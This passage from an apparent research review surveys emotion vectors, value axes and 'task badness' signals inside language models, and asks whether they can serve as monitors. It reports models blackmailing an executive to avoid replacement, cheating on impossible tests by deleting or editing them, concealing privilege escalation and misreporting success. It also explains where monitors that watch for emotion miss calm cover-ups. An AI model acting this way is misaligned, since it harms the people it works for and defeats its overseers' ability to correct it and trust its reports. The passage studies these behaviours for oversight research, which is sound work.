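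In another test, Sun and colleagues gave each model the person's own explanation of their appraisal, then replaced it with one from a reader who had rated the event on the opposite side of the scale. A model that relies on appraisals should change its predictions in the same direction as the human ratings. Claude, GPT and Qwen 3.5 mostly did, Llama 3.1 8B and PsyLLM responded more weakly, and EmoLLaMa hardly responded. Yet Llama had beaten the human readers at naming negative emotions. A good emotion score is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons about appraisals, because the model may only have learned which emotions go with which situations.

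Sun and colleagues also conclude that models are worse than people at explaining an appraisal. This is less certain because it rests partly on how closely the models' wording matched the original explanation. Human judges found Claude's explanations consistent with the original 57% of the time, compared with 45% for the human readers' explanations, and chose each as the best response about equally often.

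Having the models use their own explanations gave better evidence of a weakness. When GPT wrote an explanation before naming the negative emotions, its score fell from 0.630 to 0.527. Most of the models' appraisal ratings also got worse, whereas the person's own explanation improved them. The models tended to use exaggerated emotional language, which may have misled them.

The models struggled most with accountability, control and certainty, and did relatively well on relevance. Control is the closest of these to coping potential, so an agent might recognise that a setback matters to its user but misjudge whether the user can do anything about it.

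### A direction for being on the right track

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) starts from the value function in reinforcement learning and investigates whether a language model has a similar internal estimate of how likely its current approach is to succeed. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

They used a guessing game to produce text in which the prospects of success change at a known point. The player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 for success or −1 for failure. It has up to five attempts at each paragraph. It eventually discovers the criterion and then succeeds on its first attempt at each new paragraph.

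Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 games in Qwen's style, using 50 criteria, and Qwen processed them as though the player's turns were its own. Qwen didn't play the game itself because its attempts would have been hard to control.

Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph after the discovery, for example "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The player has met the criterion once it writes the dash. They therefore calculated:

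value axis = average activity after the dash − average activity before it

and averaged the result over all the games. To measure the value of any new text, they checked how closely the model's activity pointed along this axis.

Jiang and colleagues tested the axis on 25 criteria that they hadn't used to build it. At layers 21 and 22, a random word from after the criterion was met scored higher than a random word from before it over 95% of the time. But the words after that point also come later in the paragraph, so an axis that detected only position could do well on the same test. Jiang and colleagues accept that the axis may include quirks of the game, which makes their results from other tasks more important.

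In one of these, Qwen attempted 455 problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. The researchers then asked whether its answer was correct and supplied "yes" or "no" as Qwen's reply, and the axis was higher on "yes". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the axis was higher on "no", so it wasn't just detecting agreement. Its level before the reply also predicted fairly well whether Qwen would express confidence.

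The axis dropped sharply just before Qwen backtracked, which the researchers detected from words such as "Wait" and "Actually". This is roughly what a supervisor would hope to see, because the signal changed before any doubt appeared in the model's text.

Results for code were more mixed. The researchers compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions. The correct ones tended to score higher, but the difference was clearest when the damage was shuffled lines or variable names shortened to single letters. Real bugs and syntax errors were harder to detect. Short variable names make a program harder to read but don't normally stop it working, so the axis seems to depend partly on whether code looks right. A neat but wrong fix from the coding agent might therefore score well.

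Jiang and colleagues also steered Qwen along the axis. Steering upward made Qwen more likely to predict that a half-finished solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. Qwen also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering downward had the opposite effects, including long programs with rambling comments. This suggests that the axis acts as a modulator, affecting whether the model continues or changes course.

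### How preference training changed the value axis

Training can change what scores high on the axis even when nobody intends it to. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

The preferred word had the highest value on the list in 21% of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The change also appeared in ordinary sentences, where the value of preferred words rose about 25 times as much as that of other words. When the researchers trained ten more copies to avoid a word, that word had the lowest value in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

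They then asked 20 of the trained models to solve programming problems and to use their preferred word when naming functions and variables. The models wrote less code and fewer comments, much as they did when steered upwards. Other words had little effect, and words that models had learned to avoid had the opposite effect. A preference for "grapefruit" has nothing to do with whether a program works, yet it apparently made the models behave more confidently. So a supervisor who saw a high value for the coding agent's fix couldn't assume that the fix itself had caused it.

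The axis also isn't a good detector of what a model prefers. After training, a word other than the preferred one still had the highest value in nearly two-thirds of trials. The preferred word's value rose when the word appeared in the model's own answer, but not when it appeared in the user's list. Raising the value of an option on that list didn't make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret the axis as the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable it finds the word. They still suggest using the axis to measure a model's goals, but these results make that look difficult.

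Later training affected the axis in less artificial settings too. Among 55,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, those with the lowest values included "is Taiwan China?" and those with the highest included precise requests to extract data from a passage. The researchers didn't find this pattern in the version of Qwen that had learned only to predict text. Fine-tuning on a mathematics or science benchmark raised the value of answers to new questions from that benchmark, but not of answers to questions from a benchmark the model hadn't trained on.

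They also built a value axis for a larger model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B. Another team had trained a version of this model to treat any mention of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign that it was being evaluated. That version scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on the axis for prompts mentioning Wood Labs than for prompts suggesting ordinary use. The original model showed almost no difference. The trained version may associate evaluation with reward, or the evaluation tasks may have had a clearer standard of success. Either way, an alert threshold that a supervisor chose during testing might be wrong once the agent was in use.

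### Reward in a maze of emoji

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) examines how reward affects a model's internal activity. The researchers trained several language models to move around a grid of emoji, chosen because they had no pleasant or unpleasant associations. One emoji brought a reward, one brought a penalty, and a third brought a very small penalty per step. The researchers call these Gold, Mold and Path, but the models saw only the emoji.

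After training, they calculated a direction for each outcome:

Gold direction = average activity on routes ending on Gold − average on all other routes

Mold direction = average activity on routes ending on Mold − average on all other routes

The two directions were nearly opposite. The subtraction would have guaranteed this if every route had ended on Gold or Mold, but some ended on Path. The directions were still roughly opposite when the researchers compared Gold and Mold each with Path alone.

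Han and colleagues then added the directions to the models' activity during tasks unrelated to the maze. The Mold direction made the models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers, refuse more requests and backtrack in long loops. It also made words about failure and impossibility more likely. The Gold direction had the opposite effects. The pattern appeared in several model families, and it mostly remained when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.

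The same directions worked in models that had never trained on the maze. The researchers conclude that the axis already existed and reinforcement learning connected the maze to it. They call it a functional welfare axis because it seems to track whether the model is succeeding or failing at its goals. They don't claim that the model experiences anything.

This is good evidence that the models have some general direction for success and failure, but it is less clear that the axis detects success when the model isn't told it has succeeded. As Williams describes the test on school mathematics problems, the researchers told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" and measured immediately afterwards, so any representation of praise and criticism might have passed. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result, in which a replica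 of the axis in Gemma 3 27B moved towards distress when users kept rejecting the model's answers.

The axis is also only loosely related to emotion. Williams reports a cosine similarity of 0.12 between the axis and the direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Gold and Mold, however, fell on the expected sides.

Williams makes a more serious objection for anyone interested in an agent's values. Han and colleagues built the axis from the ends of routes, so it represents outcomes the model has reached or is about to reach. They didn't find separate values for the options the model was choosing between, such as going north or east. A supervisor could therefore see that the coding agent was doing badly, but not that it valued deleting the failing test above reporting the problem.

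Gilg and colleagues (2026) came closer to this. They found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers each of two tasks, and steering along it could make Gemma-3-27B choose the task it would otherwise reject. But removing the direction hardly changed the model's normal choices, and steering had no effect in a larger Qwen model. So the direction is probably only part of how Gemma makes these choices.

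### Which appraisals do the signals match?

| Appraisal | Evidence about people in a text | Evidence about the model's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal congruence | Probes for pleasantness | Functional welfare axis |
| Expectedness | Probes for suddenness and predictability | None |
| Coping potential | Models judge control poorly | Value axis, in part |
| Goal relevance | Models judge it fairly well | None |

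Goal congruence has the best match. An event's congruence should depend on the agent's goals, and Han and colleagues tested something close to this. When they swapped which emoji brought the reward, the effects followed the reward rather than the emoji. Pleasantness is a looser match, because something can be pleasant, such as an unexpected smell of fresh bread, without helping any particular goal.

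The value axis is harder to match to an appraisal. EMA sets coping potential to the probability that a plan will work, and Jiang and colleagues define value in almost the same way. But coping potential should also depend on what else the agent could do. Suppose two coding agents each have a 10% chance of succeeding with their current fix, but one has three other promising ideas and the other has none. Both would have the same value under this definition, even though only the second is stuck.

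Steering experiments don't settle whether models track coping potential. Pushing the value axis down makes Qwen backtrack, while steering along the Mold direction produces both backtracking and refusals. An agent should backtrack if it thinks another approach could still solve the problem and refuse if it thinks it can't solve it, so the functional welfare axis doesn't seem to separate high coping potential from low.

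To find a signal for expectedness, researchers would have to compare equally bad outcomes that the model did and didn't predict. None of these experiments did that. A language model does give a probability to every possible next word, which an engineer could use to calculate surprise. If the coding agent gave "failed" a probability of 0.9 just before reading it in the test log, its surprise would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. But this number also depends on the log's wording. For example, the model might give "failed" a low probability only because it gave "error" a high one.

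Goal relevance could be the distance from the middle of either axis, since both good and bad events would then score high. Testing this would require events that don't matter to the model's task, such as a notice about an unrelated package, and the experiments didn't include any.

They also did not look for a signal of whether the model's own plan breaks a rule, so a coding agent that planned to delete a failing test might still have a high value.

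## Does changing these signals change how a model behaves?

In the steering experiments so far, changing a model's internal signals made it more or less confident, or changed how often it backtracked or refused a request. A supervisor would care more about whether such a signal can cause an agent to cheat or harm someone, and whether reducing the signal would prevent this. Researchers tested both in 2026, partly by giving coding agents tests that were impossible to pass.

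### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about each. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activity, skipping the first 49 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story because the emotion might not be clear yet.

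emotion vector = average activity on stories about that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they took some Tylenol and feel great because their pain is gone. Raising the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg changes only one digit but makes the "terrified" vector more active. The user isn't frightened, so the vector seems to reflect the model's own assessment of the danger. This assessment is close to an appraisal, although it concerns the user's situation rather than the model's task.

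The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current phrase or the next one, not a lasting mood. Readings just before Claude's reply strongly predicted the emotion in the reply (0.87) but had almost no correlation with readings at the end of the user's message (0.11). A supervisor who wanted to know how an agent had been doing over an afternoon would therefore have to combine many readings, all from the agent's own turns.

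To find out whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues described 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer in every pair, presented in both orders. They converted the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (−0.74).

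The researchers then steered the model with 35 of the vectors while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the effects of steering closely matched the vectors' original correlations with preference (r = 0.85).

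This is good evidence that the vectors influence what Claude says it prefers. In Qwen, by contrast, raising an option on the value axis didn't make the model choose it. But Claude only stated its preferences and didn't do any of the activities. Steering with "hostile" may also have made an activity seem nastier to Claude without changing its preferences.

### Blackmail and impossible tests

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes two tests of more serious behaviour. In one, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios. The released version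 rarely does this.

The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read other people's desperate emails, and again when it noted that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards desperation and away from calm raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%.

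Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A supervisor who counted only blackmail might mistake the effect of the stronger steering for an improvement. Turning down the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, so an engineer who tried to calm a model by removing its unpleasant emotions one at a time could make it more dangerous.

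In the other test, Claude had to write programs that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers within a time limit that no legitimate solution could meet. Claude noticed that all the lists in the tests shared a mathematical property, and used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when Claude considered cheating, and subsided when the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, steering towards desperation increased cheating and steering towards calm reduced it.

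When the researchers turned down "calm", the emotion was obvious in the model's text, which included outbursts in capitals and the question "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Turning up "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes still read as composed and methodical. In those cases, someone monitoring only the text would have had no emotional cue that anything was wrong.

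Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, show that an internal state can influence a model's choice even when the text is identical. They first had models write short passages, without steering, about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They then had each model process the same passages again, and steered it towards pleasant or unpleasant states during the passages about one zone. After switching the steering off, they asked the model to choose which zone to continue in.

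In five of the seven open models tested, pleasant steering made the model favour that zone and unpleasant steering made it favour the other. The text was the same in every condition, so the effect must have come from the stored results of earlier processing, which a model reuses as it writes.

These findings are a good reason to monitor a model's internal signals as well as its text. Anthropic suggests that a spike in desperation or panic could be an early warning to check the model's output more carefully. Its usefulness would depend on how often spikes come before bad behaviour and how often they are false alarms.

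### A direction for tasks going badly

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) measured how changing a signal they call "task badness" affects a model's behavior. They had three open models (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B) each write short stories about 50 tasks, such as tracking down a memory leak, tuning an old piano or reviving a sourdough starter. In some stories the work was going well, and in others every fix broke something else. They told the models not to mention emotions or state how the task was going, and none of the stories involved cheating.

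task badness = average activity on stories going badly − average activity on stories going well

They checked the direction by showing each model a failed test followed by a sentence saying that the model's fix had failed N times and that the test had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but not with the number of seconds.

The direction partly resembles two appraisals. It rises as events go against the goal, as an appraisal of low goal congruence would. In Qwen, it also makes words such as "unable" more likely, which suggests low coping potential. However, it is almost unrelated to the value axis (a cosine similarity of 0.00), even though both are supposed to track whether a task is going well. The researchers suggest this may be because the two teams built their directions so differently.

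### Forecasting cheating

The main experiment used ImpossibleBench, which takes real programming tasks and makes their tests contradict each other, so no honest fix can pass. The instructions forbid the agent to edit the tests. Ideally, the agent would report that the task is impossible, but models often edit or delete the failing test, or write code that works only for that test.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated with 48 in which it didn't. In the cheating runs, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the model's activity in the ten turns before Qwen first changed a test. In the runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2% over a comparable period. The two groups started to diverge about five turns before the cheating.

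For each run, the researchers then compared the last three turns before the cheating with a period ten to twenty turns before it. The rise between the two periods separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.77, which means that if one run is picked at random from each group, the cheating run will have the larger rise 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The level of task badness at any one moment is much less informative. An alarm set at the level at which some runs cheated would also have gone off in 73% of the runs without cheating. The fixed alert for low coping potential could have the same problem. Comparing each run with its own earlier readings would be better.

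Even an alarm based on the rise would often be wrong where cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the rises in runs with and without cheating follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.77, an alarm sensitive enough to catch 40 of the 50 runs with cheating would also flag about 400 of the other 950. Only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

A live monitor would probably do worse. The researchers knew when each agent had cheated and looked at the turns just before, while a monitor would have to check every turn without knowing whether cheating was coming.

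The timing of a check also matters because cheating brings the signal back down. In Qwen, task badness peaked at 6.5% just after the first change to a test but averaged 0.8% over the last three turns, close to the level in runs on a solvable version of the task. Agents that kept failing without cheating ended at 5.6%. A supervisor who looked only at the final readings would therefore think the cheating agent had solved the task and worry about the honest one. A sudden fall could be a reason to check what the agent just did, although a genuine fix would probably cause one too.

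The results were weaker in the other models. Gemma showed a similar rise on ImpossibleBench, but the groups differed less. In another test, Gemma had to write business documents for a reviewer who never accepted them, and could open a competitor's document to copy from. Task badness differed between the cheating runs and the others only at the moment of cheating. Most agents that cheated did so after one rejection or none, so the signal had little time to build up.

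GPT-OSS attempted programming puzzles with access to a function that returned the answer, but it was told not to use the function. Its task badness was high throughout the runs where it cheated, but also in runs where it failed without cheating. For this model, the signal showed that an agent was failing, but not whether it would cheat. The researchers think this may be because GPT-OSS does little reasoning between its actions, whereas Qwen reasons at length.

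A rise in task badness could help a supervisor decide which of Qwen's long, failing runs to examine first. The signal isn't accurate enough as a forecast to justify stopping a run automatically, and an engineer would have to retest it for each new model and type of task.

### Preventing cheating

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also steered the models to see whether task badness helps cause cheating. They measured steering strength as a fraction of the overall size of the model's activity. On an ImpossibleBench task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting task badness at a strength of 0.125 reduced the rate to 83%, and stronger steering reduced it further. On a second task, where Qwen normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding task badness raised the rate to 75% at a strength of 0.125 and 87% at 0.25.

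The researchers also checked whether agents that didn't cheat still noticed that the tests contradicted each other. After each rejected fix, the researchers looked at whether the agent's reply pointed out the contradiction.

| Strength of subtraction | Runs that cheated | Replies that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At 0.25, the agent understood its situation and kept trying honest fixes for longer. Its scores on general benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. In the runs where it still cheated, it typically did so at turn 62 instead of turn 45. In the others, it kept going until it had used up all its submissions. That is better than cheating, but a user would usually prefer the agent to stop and report that the task is impossible. With more attempts, the agent might also have cheated in some of these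 runs.

At 0.5, cheating stopped because the agent no longer recognised that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even just after a message that the test had failed. One agent took the letter F in the test output, which marks a failure, as confirmation of a pass. Wishful thinking in EMA can have a similar effect.

Ordinary checks could easily miss this fault. At the same strength, Qwen solved a normal version of the task in all 20 attempts, because assuming that the tests have passed does no harm when they actually have. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 5.8 points, which indicates a problem but isn't enough to identify it. Anyone trying to make an agent calmer therefore needs to test it on tasks where it has to notice its own failures.

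### What the steering changed

Some of the reduction in cheating may have come from disturbing the model in general. At a strength of 0.25, subtracting a random direction made no difference, but subtracting nostalgia, which has nothing to do with the task, reduced cheating from 97% to 83%. Subtracting a direction for impossible tasks reduced it to 80%, and subtracting desperation reduced it to 64%. Subtracting task badness had a larger effect than any of these, reducing cheating to 39%.

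The researchers then split the task badness direction into two parts. A combination of 53 emotion vectors could reproduce the first part, which made up 34% of the direction's squared length even though the models had instructions to keep emotion out of the stories. The remainder overlapped with the direction for impossible tasks and is probably closer to an appraisal of the task. Subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder at the same strength reduced it only to 70%.

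In Qwen, a blend of distress-like emotions affected cheating more than the part that seems to represent the state of the work. This is some evidence against the idea that appraisals would be the most useful signals to adjust. But the emotional part may also include the model's appraisals, since emotion vectors respond to the situations that cause emotions.

The table shows how steering affected cheating in each model. For Gemma and GPT-OSS, it gives the strongest steering tested in each direction.

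| Model and task | Normal rate | Task badness subtracted | Task badness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, contradictory tests | 97% | 39% | not reported |
| Qwen, second contradictory task | 41% | not reported | 87% |
| Gemma, contradictory tests | 42% | 20% | 56% |
| Gemma, business documents | 35% | 32% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, puzzles with a forbidden function | 18.7% | 4.0% | 16.5% |

Neither change in Gemma's business documents was statistically significant. The researchers point out that the instructions didn't clearly forbid opening the competitor's document, and suggest that task badness matters only when a model knows it is breaking a rule. This explanation would fit the other results, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and this was their only test with an ambiguous rule.

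Steering with task badness greatly reduced cheating in GPT-OSS, but steering in one of two random directions reduced it further, to 0.7%. The other random direction left cheating unchanged. The random direction that reduced cheating also tripled the length of the model's output and raised the share of puzzles it solved honestly to 60%, so the model seems to have cheated less because it thought for longer. By the rule the researchers had set in advance, the effect in GPT-OSS therefore wasn't specific to task badness.

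### Steering beyond the natural range

The signal also changes far more under steering than it does on its own. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, its task badness signal rose by about 2.3% of the size of the model's activity, while the moderate steering subtracted 25%. On the second task, adding 12.5% raised cheating by 34 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to the size of the change, a natural rise of 2.3% would add roughly 6 points.

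The true effect could be larger, because the researchers steered at only one layer and a natural change may involve many. They still conclude that natural variation in task badness probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in 25 open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, other unpleasant emotions and bodily sensations that don't hurt. It became more active when a user insulted or manipulated the model, but not when the user was suffering.

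The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5 32B to stop replying that an AI can't feel pain, and asked it to choose between two buttons. One deleted the user's poems and photos of their children, and the other did nothing. The model chose to delete them in 75% of trials when steered along the pain direction, in 13% with random steering, and never without steering. It chose to delete its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, equally often. When the choice was between deleting the photos and deleting the user's spam folder, it deleted the photos 94% of the time.

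Steering seems to have disrupted the model's avoidance of harm without damaging its general knowledge, since it could still answer factual questions as well as before. Two other results do not fit the explanations that pain made the model want to cause harm or that it would do anything for relief. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Steering also made it less likely to press a button that offered relief with no drawback (56%, down from 86%).

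A different unpleasant direction had nearly the opposite effect on relief-seeking. Berg and Kaiser gave another model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool that cancelled any steering, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns when they steered it towards unpleasant states, compared with about 7% for random directions. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but they suggest that an engineer can't predict what a signal will do just from knowing that it represents something unpleasant.

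The pain direction also worked only within a narrow range of strengths. At half the strength, most of the model's choices were close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, its choices depended on which button came first. Tagliabue and colleagues also replayed 140 conversations in which a user insulted, manipulated or dismissed the model, treatment that activates the direction naturally. Without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 choices.

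These experiments show that changing an internal signal can greatly change how often a model cheats or causes harm. They are much weaker evidence that the same signal drives such behaviour at its natural strength. An engineer who wanted to use task badness to prevent cheating would have to find a safe steering strength for each model, compare the result with random steering, and keep checking that the agent could still tell a failed test from a passed one.

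## Do the signals mean what their names say?

Steering can show that a signal affects behaviour without showing what the signal represents. When the "desperate" vector rises in a coding agent that keeps failing, the agent may be in a state that works like desperation and pushes it to cheat. Or the vector may represent the agent's situation, such as having few options left, because people usually describe such situations in desperate terms.

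*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) sets out these two hypotheses. Under the second, the model represents features of its situation, such as how tight its constraints are, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo an action, and then does what fits that kind of situation. Emotion vectors would then capture only the part of this representation that matches human emotion words.

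Researchers derive emotion vectors from stories about each emotion, so they would find one for "desperate" under either hypothesis. The vectors' arrangement, with pleasant and unpleasant emotions at opposite ends, is weak evidence for functional emotions. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) found a similar arrangement in Gemma 2 27B, a model with no training as an assistant. Much of it was already present in the table that turns each word into numbers before the network does any processing, and a lookup table isn't in any state.

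### The evidence from Mythos Preview

Peiris relies mainly on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined early versions of the model with emotion vectors and two other tools. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activity into many "features", which researchers name after the text that activates them. An activation verbalizer is a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words, though its descriptions can include made-up details.

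In one set of experiments, Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before the model took a destructive action, such as deleting files without being asked, and had the model continue. Steering it towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effects. In sessions without steering, vectors for pleasant emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before pauses to think.

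An engineer would not have predicted this from the vectors' names and the earlier finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards calm made it cheat less. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and behaviours were different, but they show that making a model calmer is not a general safety measure.

Peiris points out that steering towards "perfectionist" also made Mythos Preview more careful. Paranoia and perfectionism could plausibly both work by making the model treat its situation as risky. But paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, so they could also lead to caution in different ways, as they can in people.

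In the second piece of evidence, Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that had no proof. The "desperate" vector rose as its attempts failed, fell when it turned to a trivial case, and spiked when it expressed doubt that this case would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented an incorrect final proof.

Appraisal theory would predict satisfaction with a wrong proof, because people who believe they have succeeded feel satisfied whether or not they are right. This counts against Peiris's view that such satisfaction is anomalous if the vectors represent emotions.

 

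The two hypotheses are also less opposed than they look if, as appraisal theory holds, emotions follow from how someone evaluates a situation. A supervisor needs to know which representation the behaviour depends on.

Steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more, even when its text stayed composed. Peiris argues that real desperation should be visible, but people can hide desperation too. Peiris later states the result backwards, saying that the steering changed the model's tone but not its behaviour.

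The third piece of evidence is that the system card gives no emotion readings for two sessions in which Mythos Preview tried to hide what it had done. In one, it lacked permission to edit some files, so it planted code that would run with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task and submitted it with a widened margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for strategic manipulation were active in both sessions.

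| Behaviour | Emotion vectors | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Reported | Reported |
| Cheating after repeated failure | Reported | Not reported |
| Concealing a violation | Not reported | Reported |

Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during the concealment and running the autoencoder on the failed tasks. If the vectors stayed flat while the manipulation features were active, something important would lie outside the emotional directions. A clear emotional pattern would support the first hypothesis. The autoencoder would show whether features for cheating become active before desperation rises.

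There seems to be no published result from either test. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 lists emotion probes only for interviews about the model's welfare, and that of the September card for Mythos 5.1 lists none.

Peiris also suggests comparing the directions of the concealment features and the emotion vectors, which needs no new sessions. Anthropic did this for a feature representing unsafe code. The most similar emotions were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13, so each vector alone accounts for less than 2% (0.13²) of the feature's squared length. But activations along two perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together if the same situations trigger both, so measuring the emotion vectors' activations during the concealment would be a better test.

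### What an emotion monitor could miss

Watching for desperation should give a supervisor warning of dangerous behaviour if that behaviour depends on emotion-like states. But if it depends on a wider representation of the situation, the supervisor would see only the part that has an emotional name, and might miss a cover-up that the agent carries out calmly.

Mythos Preview once did almost exactly what the coding agent in earlier examples was tempted to do. It had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion.

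A monitor limited to emotion words would miss the feature for self-aware rule-breaking that was active during the deletion. The verbalizer also described worry about a penalty for deleting tests, and thoughts about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for those thoughts, possibly because the autoencoder was too small. Adding features to an emotion monitor would therefore help but wouldn't make it complete. Anthropic expects its models to represent many human psychological and physiological states besides emotions.

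The emotions a monitor covers can also be misleading. Anthropic had four Claude models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 tasks. The tasks they preferred tended to activate energetic, or high-arousal, emotions (correlations of 0.35 to 0.43), but the link to pleasant emotions was inconsistent (−0.14 to 0.22). In Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" was among the three emotions most associated with preferred tasks. A supervisor who saw the "enraged" vector rise would probably guess that the model disliked the task. Many of the preferred tasks involved hard problems or people in difficulty, so the vector may have reflected what the task was about.

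Researchers often check whether a signal's name fits by looking at the text where it peaks, but this is unreliable too. Hollowell found that at least 52% of the emotion vectors in Gemma peaked on tokens that carry no concept. When a document contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak was on that word only 6.1% of the time. Averaging over a passage is safer, because emotional passages activated the vectors more broadly.

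### Do the signals reorganise processing?

Goldenberg and Gross object to the word "emotion" for a different reason. They argue that human emotions involve both interpreting a situation and reorganising how the person processes everything else. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats, affects memory and prepares the person to flee. These changes occur together and last for a while.

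Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude partly does the first, because its emotion vectors respond to context. But in brain studies, instances of the same emotion vary a great deal, as Barrett's constructionism predicts. Goldenberg and Gross therefore think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the concept of fear than the state.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) offers some support. In the study, 72 people and eight models imagined 270 emotional situations and rated them on 17 appraisals. The models' ratings varied less within each emotion than people's did and differed more between emotions. A model's "anger" may therefore cover a narrower range of situations than a person's. But the study compared answers to questions and didn't measure the models' internal activity. An emotion vector is also an average over many stories, so researchers would get a single vector even if the stories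 produced very different activity.

On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross argue that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, and that emotion vectors change the output as any other part of the context would, without narrowing attention or speeding up decisions.

The best reply is the experiment on destructive actions, in which frustration made Mythos Preview stop and think more often before acting. Frustration therefore changed how much processing the model did as well as what it produced. Steering along the value axis similarly changes how often a model backtracks. The point about fixed structure is also weak. A moment of fear doesn't rewire a person's brain either. A language model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier word, depends on the content, and the model can process a problem for longer by writing more.

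This reply doesn't fully answer them, because they want evidence of lasting changes across several systems at once. Emotion vectors mostly track the current phrase. Task badness is a better candidate for a lasting state, since it builds over many turns and reducing it makes Qwen keep trying honest fixes for longer. But these experiments didn't test whether attention narrowed at the same time.

The disagreement affects what engineers need to test. If a rise in the "afraid" signal came with all the effects of human fear, a supervisor could expect haste and narrow attention without testing for them. Until someone shows that it does, an engineer has to measure each effect separately.

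### What task badness is made of

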